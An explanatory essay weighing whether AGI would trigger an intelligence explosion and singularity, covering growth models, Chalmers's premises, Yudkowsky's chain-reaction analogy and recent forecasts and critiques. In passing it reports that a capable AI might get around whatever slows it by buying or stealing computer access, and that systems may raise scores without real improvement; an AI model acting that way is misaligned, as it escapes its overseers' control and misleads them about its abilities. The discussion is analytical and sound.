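# Whether AGI would bring a technological singularity, and why general capability need not make problems trivial

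## What a technological singularity would be

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that human affairs change beyond what people can foresee or control. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1950s his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary human progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the idea to superhuman intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed use of it to a column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. His best-known statement of it is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium.

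Today the question is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Some researchers expect that AGI would improve itself so quickly that technology would advance almost without limit. Others expect progress to speed up, but not to that extent. Either way, some problems may stay hard for any intelligence because they need too much computation or because solving them requires waiting for experimental results.

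### Basic terms

Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AGI is a less demanding standard, and the two need not arrive together. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it or, in another common usage, how quickly it transforms the economy. The two can differ greatly, since a system could far surpass people inside a laboratory years before factories and hospitals change much.

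An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define rapid as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. The paper's authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

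Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop behind such an explosion, in which AI contributes to building its successors, which contribute more to building theirs. The loop can run through a single program rewriting its own code or, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, through a whole research organisation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, applying it to cases where humans do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

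Under a definition that broad, the statement that recursive self-improvement has begun is not very informative unless it specifies how much of the work humans still do. For instance, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. That is recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, but it is far from a laboratory that runs without researchers, and it does not settle whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

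*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and a singularity as the end state. Neither of the first two has to lead to the next. Self-improvement can run for decades without an explosion, and an explosion in AI capability could leave most of the physical economy much as it was.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

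People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted its uses into three schools, and this classification is still useful.

One school uses "singularity" to mean steadily accelerating change. Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. At that pace, twenty years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000 would take fourteen years, the same amount again would take seven, and the whole twenty-first century would hold about 20,000 years' worth. To show how people underestimate such growth, he describes a lake where the lily pads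 double every few days. The owner thinks it safe to go on holiday when the pads cover less than 1% of the water, but seven doublings later they cover all of it. Because the curve is smooth, Kurzweil thinks he can predict when milestones will arrive. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI that can do everything a person can by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

Vinge instead meant a point past which people cannot predict what will happen, "where our models must be discarded". He thought its essential feature was the arrival of minds greater than human ones, without which there would only be a glut of new technology. He argued by analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection works on them. People can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be about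 as far ahead of people as people are of animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's position has a modest form and a strong one. The modest form, that a world with smarter minds in it would be very strange, is easy to accept. The strong form is that nobody can predict anything about such a world, for the same reason that nobody can foresee a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win. Kurzweil also rejected the strong form, although he likens the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that hides the inside from anyone outside. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) says that seeing past the horizon is difficult but that people can make meaningful statements about the other side.

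The remaining school uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement in intelligence leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, the process grows until it reaches a physical limit. If it leads to fewer than one, the process dies away. An intelligence explosion does not require a smooth curve or a long historical trend.

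The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the date when AI becomes smarter than people. The forecast contradicts the claim that nobody can predict what happens after that date. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because AIs doing research at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace set by human engineers.

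Most of the current dispute is about the intelligence explosion. Models of diminishing returns, estimates of how many chips AI research needs and measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers all bear on whether the loop would run away. Kurzweil's curves matter mainly as evidence about whether acceleration is the historical norm. Arguments from computational complexity (the study of how much computation a problem requires) and from slow experiments are about what a very capable system could do once it exists, so they concern the singularity in the broad sense of a transformation of all technology. They also weaken the strong form of Vinge's claim. A proof that no method can solve a certain problem quickly would apply to a superintelligence too, so people could know at least that much about it in advance.

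Another, more recent usage is looser. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that leading AI developers believe the singularity has arrived, and defined it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. A coding assistant that helps build the next model may already meet this definition, which leaves open whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

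### Exponential growth and growth in finite time

The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Kurzweil's example is the function 1/x, which exceeds every finite value as x approaches zero.

Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity that doubles every two years is 32 times larger after ten years and about a thousand times larger after twenty, but it is finite at every date. It also has no moment of take-off, because where the curve appears to bend depends on how the axes are scaled. Kurzweil called this bend the "knee of the curve" in his 2005 book, but he conceded the following year that the curve looks the same everywhere. He then based his argument mainly on the effects of growth, which are small when a network grows from 10,000 computers to 20,000 and large when it grows from 10 million to 20 million.

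To reach infinity by a fixed date, the doublings have to come faster and faster. Ord and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, both present a toy model that descends from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the job. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the doubling after that takes six months, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never add up to more than 4. Four years after the start, the model has completed infinitely many doublings. (At the end of each doubling, t years in, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times its starting value, which is Kurzweil's 1/x again.)

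For a singularity, doubling times have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. In the last column below, they shrink too slowly for that: the doublings take 2 years, then 1, then ⅔, then ½.

| Doublings completed | Size relative to the start | Years elapsed if every doubling takes 2 years | Years elapsed if each takes half as long as the last | Years elapsed if the nth takes 2/n years |
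|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 | 5.86 |

In the in-between case, the total time keeps rising slowly without limit, so growth never becomes infinite. Still, after ten years the quantity has doubled more than eighty times, to over a trillion trillion times its starting value.

Ord adds a complication that matters for AI, which improves through a loop of building a model, using it for research and building the next. Suppose each turn of the loop takes six months however good the AI gets, and successive turns multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to about six weeks and then to about three weeks. Yet after two years the loop has turned only four times, and capability is 32,768 times its starting value, which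 is enormous but finite. It remains finite at every later date. Capability could grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the turns themselves shrank towards zero, and training a model or building a chip will always take some time.

Hutter defines a singularity strictly as infinite change in finite time, and thinks that the laws of physics will probably prevent one. Kurzweil himself could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the curve to rise to infinity. People in the field expect an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top.

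This objection to the singularity is weaker than it sounds, because the limits may be very far away. Hutter argues that today's computers fall so far short of the physical limits that a planet turned into the best possible computing material would be a reasonable approximation to a singularity. Growth could also accelerate for only a short time and still increase capability by many orders of magnitude. The important question is therefore how far and how fast progress goes before it slows, since a process that stops after one doubling would lead to a quite different world from one that stops after thirty.

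### From AGI to a singularity in five steps

The inference from "AGI exists" to "a singularity follows" has several parts, and it helps to take them separately:

1. AGI can do AI research.
2. Its research yields better AI.
3. Each gain makes the next come sooner.
4. The process goes far before it slows.
5. The resulting capability solves problems across science and the economy.

The disputes are about the last three. AGI can do AI research almost by definition, since AI research is intellectual work and most of it happens on computers. It is also hard to deny that this research would yield some improvement, because much weaker systems have already improved AI. Among several early cases, Ord lists an AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of neural networks. Accepting both points doesn't commit anyone to expecting a singularity. Computer chips have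 long powered the software that engineers use to design better chips, as Chan and colleagues note, and that loop has not led to explosive progress.

Better AI provides more and better researchers, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Whether each gain makes the next come sooner depends on which effect is stronger. The toy model above ignored the second effect by assuming that every doubling takes the same two years of work. In real chip-making, the work required has kept rising. Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues name three frictions: limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. If the frictions outweigh the added research capacity, AGI could still speed up research a good deal. Ten times the workforce would raise the pace of research once, but the increase would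 not compound.

The answer may also differ between loops. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, which needs only better algorithms and data on existing chips, from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology and one that needs AI to improve both chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI will probably automate it first. If that loop is too weak to cause an explosion alone, the wider loops might still cause one, at the pace people can build factories.

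AI progress could accelerate for only two doublings if training runs cannot get any shorter, or if intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level. So even if we had evidence that it is accelerating now, we would know little about how far it will go.

The last step is from more capable AI to faster technological progress in the wider world. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they allow that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because running experiments, setting up supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulation all take time. Someone can therefore consistently believe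 in an intelligence explosion and doubt that a singularity in the broad sense would follow.

AI could also become superhuman without an intelligence explosion. Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion, argues that people spend too much effort on whether an explosion will happen. In about three years, AI went from failing at the addition of four-digit numbers to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He thinks a few more years at the same steady rate would make AI superhuman in most fields anyway. He may well be right, but the speed of progress still matters to whoever has to prepare for it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

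## The case that AGI would set off runaway progress

The case for an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Most quotations leave out the condition that follows, which is that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. A passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, excerpted on Bookmate, includes it.

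The argument requires that the machine can design something better than itself, which follows from its being a better designer than people. People designed the first such machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design, and a better designer can exceed that limit. But this establishes only one round of improvement. For the process to continue, each new machine must also be a better designer than the last, and for it to explode, the improvements must stay large and come quickly. Good assumed both, and later supporters of the idea have devoted much of their writing to justifying these assumptions.

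### Three premises and a crucial assumption

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be human-level AI, at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
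3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. He is deliberately loose about dates, allowing centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. His argument could therefore be sound even if AI never improved fast enough to meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

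Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise about human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any physical machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. He sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Anyone asking what would follow from AGI can grant this premise and start from the other two premises.

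Whether human-level AI leads to something smarter depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because nobody knows how to do it better and get geniuses. Simulating a brain isn't extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is still only that brain. But if a learning algorithm has produced a human-level system, a better algorithm or a longer learning process should produce a smarter one. In 2010 nobody knew which method would succeed. The leading AI systems now all come from machine learning, so the premise that human-level AI will come from an extendible method looks stronger than it did then. It would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit on intelligence, though an opponent could still hold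 that there is a ceiling near the human level.

Most of the dispute is about the step to superintelligence. Chalmers imagines a chain in which people build a system smarter than themselves, that system builds a smarter one, and so on. If every system can build a successor smarter by at least the same proportion, intelligence eventually passes any given level. With gains of 10% per generation, it is more than 100 times its starting value after 49 generations.

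The gains avoid shrinking from one generation to the next only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could easily be false. If the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every system is still smarter than the one that built it, but none is ever more than about 21% smarter than the original system.

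Chalmers gives some support for the thesis. He notes that it needs to hold for only one type of AI system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also points out that small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing could help bring about the computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is suggestive at best, because Turing worked on computers when the field was new, whereas a system late in the chain has to improve on a design that many clever predecessors have already improved. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defences like this one rest on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The thesis is closer to an assumption than a conclusion, and estimates of the returns to research come closest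 to testing it.

Because a critic might object that intelligence is not a single quantity, Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not assume it is. This version requires only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers can build still better ones. Other abilities then improve to the extent that they correlate with programming. An explosion in programming ability might not bring one in chemistry or diplomacy, although a brilliant programmer with no gift for chemistry might still be able to build a system that is good at it. This version fits current AI development better than the original, because AI companies put so much effort into systems that write code.

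In this scheme, defeaters are events that keep a working process from running. They include disasters such as a global war, shortages of energy or money, and decisions by people or AI systems. Diminishing returns don't count as a defeater, because they would show that the proportionality thesis is false. Governments might ban the research, or smarter-than-human systems might decline to build successors, perhaps because they saw that doing so would be against their interests. Chalmers thinks such decisions are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government would step in, the consensus was that it would not, because another country might then get there first.

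### How much each improvement pays back

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the proportionality thesis as a question about returns on investment. An AI system can use its thinking to improve its algorithms or to get more and faster computers, and the question is how much this increases the thinking it can do.

He returns to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, this time with the first artificial one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. Its growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to by splitting uranium atoms. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down. The level grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without them, *k* was only 0.9946. If *k* had reached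 1.0006 with undelayed neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So the delay matters as well as the size of the return. An AI system that can improve itself just by rewriting its software resembles a pile running on undelayed neutrons, while one that has to wait for new chip factories could have the same *k* but take years for each doubling.

Yudkowsky describes what might happen at different values of *k*. *k* would be below 1 if returns grew only with the logarithm of the work, as they do in many computing problems, where each equal step in performance takes exponentially more work. Suppose a thousand units of work produce three units of improvement. Reinvesting those three raises the total to about 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, AI gradually speeds up growth. If *k*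 is well above 1 and the delays are short, the first system to cross the threshold improves very quickly, and by the time it runs out of easy improvements, it can invent better hardware for itself.

He defends this last possibility with an argument from human evolution. The step from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens brought a substantial gain in ability, yet it did not take ten times as long as the step from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. If natural selection kept up a fairly steady pace without getting any cleverer, a designer that did get cleverer ought to accelerate. People have reinvested the gains from agriculture and science in many things, but they have never been able to reinvest them in larger or faster brains.

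Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also leaves open whether software engineers face the same sequence of difficulties as natural selection did with brains. He admits that nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to do for AI what Fermi did for uranium. Still, he thinks the comparison with a nuclear pile understates the case in one respect. Unlike uranium bricks, which do not push a control rod back out, a capable AI system might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, for example by buying or stealing access to more computers.

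### Advantages of digital researchers

Part of the case does not require each system to be smarter than the last. AI systems that only matched the best human researchers would still have several advantages over them.

One reason is that AI systems can be copied, which is central to the argument of *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel. Every human expert has to learn the subject from the beginning, but if one AI system became a world expert, its owners could run many copies and have a community of experts at once. The number of copies would depend on the hardware. If the first AGI needed a top supercomputer, people could perhaps build hundreds of such machines in a couple of years, but probably not a million.

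Speed is another reason to expect runaway progress. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond and electronic components are far faster, so Loosemore and Goertzel consider a thousandfold speed-up a conservative estimate. A system that thought a thousand times faster than people could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Faster systems would also build their successors sooner, as in Solomonoff's toy model. Chalmers extends that model by supposing that each system is 10% more intelligent than the last as well as twice as fast, so that intelligence, like speed, shows runaway growth.

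AI systems also do not sleep or take holidays. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. The forecast assumes that most AI research is essentially software engineering, the kind of work AI systems already do best.

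The last advantage is shared learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, stresses that people can copy AI systems, merge them or distil them (train one model to imitate another). Other systems can then acquire what one system has learned, using far fewer resources than it did. Human researchers have to share what they know through conversation and papers, and much of it never gets passed on.

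These differences between software and people are real, but someone can accept all of them and still reject the proportionality thesis. They imply a very large increase in research labour, but don't show that the extra labour would keep finding improvements. A thousand copies of one expert would all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### Replies to proposed bottlenecks

Loosemore and Goertzel wrote their essay in response to the futurist Anders Sandberg, who had listed possible limits on how fast intelligence can amplify itself. They assume an AGI that can understand its own design and is good enough to work in an AI laboratory, not one with just enough general intelligence to do household chores. Some of their replies are much stronger than others, judging by the assumptions behind them.

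| Proposed bottleneck | Reply | What the reply assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pour money into AGI once it worked | Money can buy what the research needs |
| Slow experiments | Laboratories are short of scientists, so they are probably not at the limit of experimental speed as well | That limit is still far away |
| Complex software | An AGI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware | A very large speed-up is possible |
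| Scarce hardware | A need for supercomputers would slow only the early stages | Hardware keeps getting cheaper |
| Limited bandwidth | Researchers can divide the work, and signals inside a machine can be much faster than in a brain | The work divides well |
| Delays from the speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that there is room for a thousandfold speed-up first | The parts of the machine sit close together |
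| A need for quantum computing | There is no evidence that the brain uses it, and if it does, the explosion would only come later | People can build suitable quantum computers |

The reply about experiments matters most to the question of a singularity. Companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. Loosemore and Goertzel infer that experiments could go faster, because it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of scientists and reached nature's top speed at the same time. But the shortage shows only what holds research back with the present number of scientists. If a laboratory had a million more, equipment and waiting times might soon hold it back instead. The new researchers would find some quicker ways to experiment, as Loosemore and Goertzel argue, but nobody can say in advance how much quicker.

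The replies about software, bandwidth and the speed of light all rely on much faster hardware, so the case depends heavily on whether such hardware is possible.

The conclusion is also more modest than it first appears. Loosemore and Goertzel define an explosion as a rise from the human level to something like 100 or 1,000 times that level, and they would count it as an explosion of sorts even if it took a century. Yet they conclude that nobody should seriously doubt that a self-understanding AGI would lead to an explosion, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that some tiny, unforeseen factor could determine the pace.

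### AI research compared with mathematics

More recent arguments rely less on what a future AGI could do and more on what current AI systems have done. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe AI will automate AI research from end to end. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026) reported two researchers' estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Ege Erdil, who was more sceptical, still put it at around 20%.

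Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes the fullest recent case. He expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. By 2030 he expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower standard than the usual one. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wrote that if human-like learners were close, the whole approach of training AI on outcomes that can be checked was "doomed".

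Patel changed his mind mainly because AI improved so quickly at mathematics. In a passage Noahpinion quotes, he generalizes that wherever people can check answers and give AI systems thousands of rounds of practice, the systems have gone from worse than most people to better than the best people within a few years. He argues that AI research also meets these conditions, so the same thing should happen there.

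He even thinks AI research suits these systems better than mathematics does. Toby Ord had pointed out that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. That is a serious weakness in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding and value a new theory more than a long list of answers. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models, and Patel notes that deep learning has needed little new theory in the last fifteen years. Working through thousands of unglamorous ideas would therefore achieve far more in AI research than in mathematics.

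Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before researchers published it in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention, a mechanism for passing information between distant parts of a text, would help models handle long sequences and train in parallel. If human researchers overlook combinations like this, a system with endless patience and knowledge of every neighbouring field might find many more. The example benefits from hindsight, though. In 2015 the right combination was one of a great many plausible ones, and somebody would have had to pay to test them.

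The comparison depends on AI research being easy to check, and part of it clearly is. In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict text, and researchers can measure its error precisely on text it has not seen. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also proposes broader tests, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly one trained only on material from before 1700 works out general relativity.

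Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A system under pressure to raise a score may learn to do so without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Patel answered that advances in learning algorithms tend to be general, so a real advance should show up on many measures. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

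Wu also doubted that AI would simply automate the production of training data, but Patel has some evidence to the contrary. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other subjects, which makes it more plausible that an automated researcher could too. For later stages of training, Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice environments than exist now.

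The other half of the comparison, plentiful practice, is weaker. A model can attempt the same mathematical problem thousands of times with little computation. Testing a new training method means training a model with it, which may occupy many chips for days, and some problems appear only in the largest models. AI research could therefore be as easy to check as mathematics and still allow far less practice.

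### An estimate of fifty times more work

Patel expects that once AI systems are as good as the best human researchers, each will do roughly 50 times more work per week than a person. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, he reasons that AI systems already work at about 10 times human speed and would also work through nights and weekends.

A week has 168 hours, so a system that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a human researcher with a 40-hour week. At 10 times the speed, it does 42 times as much work. A multiple of 50 corresponds to a human week of about 34 hours, which is reasonable if one counts only time spent on research. For a 60-hour week, the multiple is 28. The tenfold speed-up is far below the thousandfold one that Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind, so the estimate does not depend on exotic hardware.

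The estimate covers one automated researcher. A laboratory could run many, so the total increase in research work could be much larger than 50 times. But progress may not increase as much as work does. The calculation assumes that an hour of the system's work is as good as an hour of a top researcher's, and it leaves out time spent waiting. Suppose a project takes a person one week of thinking and programming, then a week-long training run. An automated researcher would finish the thinking and programming in under four hours, but the training run would still take a week, so the project would finish only about twice as fast. Running many projects at once would help if there were enough chips for all of them. And if good ideas become harder to find, 50 times the work will yield less than 50 times the progress.

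Patel's forecast allows for much of this. He expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, two OpenAI models released about six years apart. Progress would have to be about six times faster than before, but each automated researcher would do 50 times as much work as a human one, and there might be far more of them. Even that margin may be too small, because AI companies also bought vastly more computing power during those six years, and automated researchers would have to produce the same progress with the chips available in a single year.

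## The case that AI progress would speed up without running away

Many people who doubt an intelligence explosion still expect AI to improve quickly. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects faster progress than in nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison, that would put *k* below 1, so automated research would give progress only a limited boost.

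### Walsh's arguments and Yampolskiy's replies

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gave six short arguments for a similar view in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to program much of it themselves. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy (2017), answered him point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Yampolskiy had made much the same arguments a year before Walsh, but he leans towards thinking a singularity will happen.

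Walsh uses "singularity" to mean that a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then grows exponentially. He notes that whether growth is exponential depends on the units, because exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, so two people could disagree about whether the same progress was exponential.

Walsh argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence, which in people also depends on years of experience and training. In an example he adapts from Vinge, a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of chess lessons, and that an old Intel 286 chip is too slow to recognise live speech although a faster chip can do it. The chip is a poor example because the faster one succeeds only by running a speech-recognition program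 that somebody wrote, and a dog may have nothing like that program in its head. But AGI, unlike the dog, can already do the task in question, AI research, so running it faster produces more research per year even if it never gains a new kind of ability. Walsh's argument is a reason to doubt that fast hardware alone would turn AGI into superintelligence, but it gives little reason to doubt that research would speed up.

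Walsh also doubts that the human level is a special threshold. Intelligence runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and people vary too, so supporters of a human-level threshold have to say whether the runaway starts at the intelligence of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. Some answer that people are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh objects that this assumes its own conclusion, since nobody knows whether people are clever enough to build a machine that could start a runaway.

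Yampolskiy's reply relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, can compute. Human thinking is therefore universal in a sense, but so is a cheap laptop with enough memory, and such a laptop doesn't start an intelligence explosion.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical essay from the time of GPT-4, gives a better reason to treat the human level as special. If AI can do half the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the other half, which is roughly like doubling the staff. If it can do 90%, the effect is roughly like having ten times the staff. Once it can do everything, only the number of chips limits the workforce, and the essay's guess is a hundredfold increase. Most of the gain therefore comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. That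 makes the human level a threshold for the supply of research labour, whether or not the extra labour leads to a runaway.

Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to do it. He sees no reason to share Chalmers's confidence that a better learning algorithm would soon follow human-level AI. In 2016, neural networks could recognise speech but did nothing to improve deep learning, and every advance in the algorithms had taken people a lot of work. People learn new tasks all the time but find it much harder to get better at learning. Raw IQ scores have risen only slowly over the last century.

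Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too, so it would improve its successor if improvement were possible. He concedes that this possibility remains speculative, and he calls the objection probably the strongest of all. Walsh's examples are badly dated because the AI systems of 2016 each did one narrow task, while current ones write code and run experiments for the laboratories that build their successors. But even if a system were excellent at AI research, the next improvement could take more skill than the last one added. Nobody has refuted this version of the objection, which amounts to denying Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

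Walsh also points to diminishing returns, which can keep intelligence below a fixed level even if a system never stops improving. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. The mathematics is right, but this series grows so slowly that a system that started at 1 and followed it would reach only about 14 after a million steps. Such growth could be an explosion only if each step took almost no time.

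Returns may also diminish because the subject gets harder. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the more scientists understand about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. He called this the complexity brake.

Walsh also argues that some problems need more computation than any machine could supply, and that intelligence itself may have a ceiling. He compares this ceiling to Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain sizes that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Yampolskiy replies, much as Hutter does, that these limits may be too far away to matter. Walsh admits there is no reason to think people are close to the ceiling, but he sees little reason to think they are far below it.

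### Chollet on minds and civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet, in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, objects to the idea of a mind that improves itself. He argues that intelligence depends on a body and an environment as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive more than a few days. Most of what lets a person solve hard problems is also outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. On this view, the improvement happens in civilisation as a whole, which has been improving itself for centuries without an explosion and uses AI as one more tool.

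Yudkowsky replied that differences between brains still matter a great deal. A chimpanzee raised in the same home as human children does not become a scientist. Human brains evolved for life as hunter-gatherers but were good enough to get people to the Moon, so their abilities are not tied closely to one environment.

Chollet's point about civilisation is harder to answer, but it may not support the sceptics. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so they start with much of civilisation's knowledge, and thousands of copies working together would form a research community. If communities do the improving, the pace of progress would depend on how fast a community made up mostly of AI systems improves.

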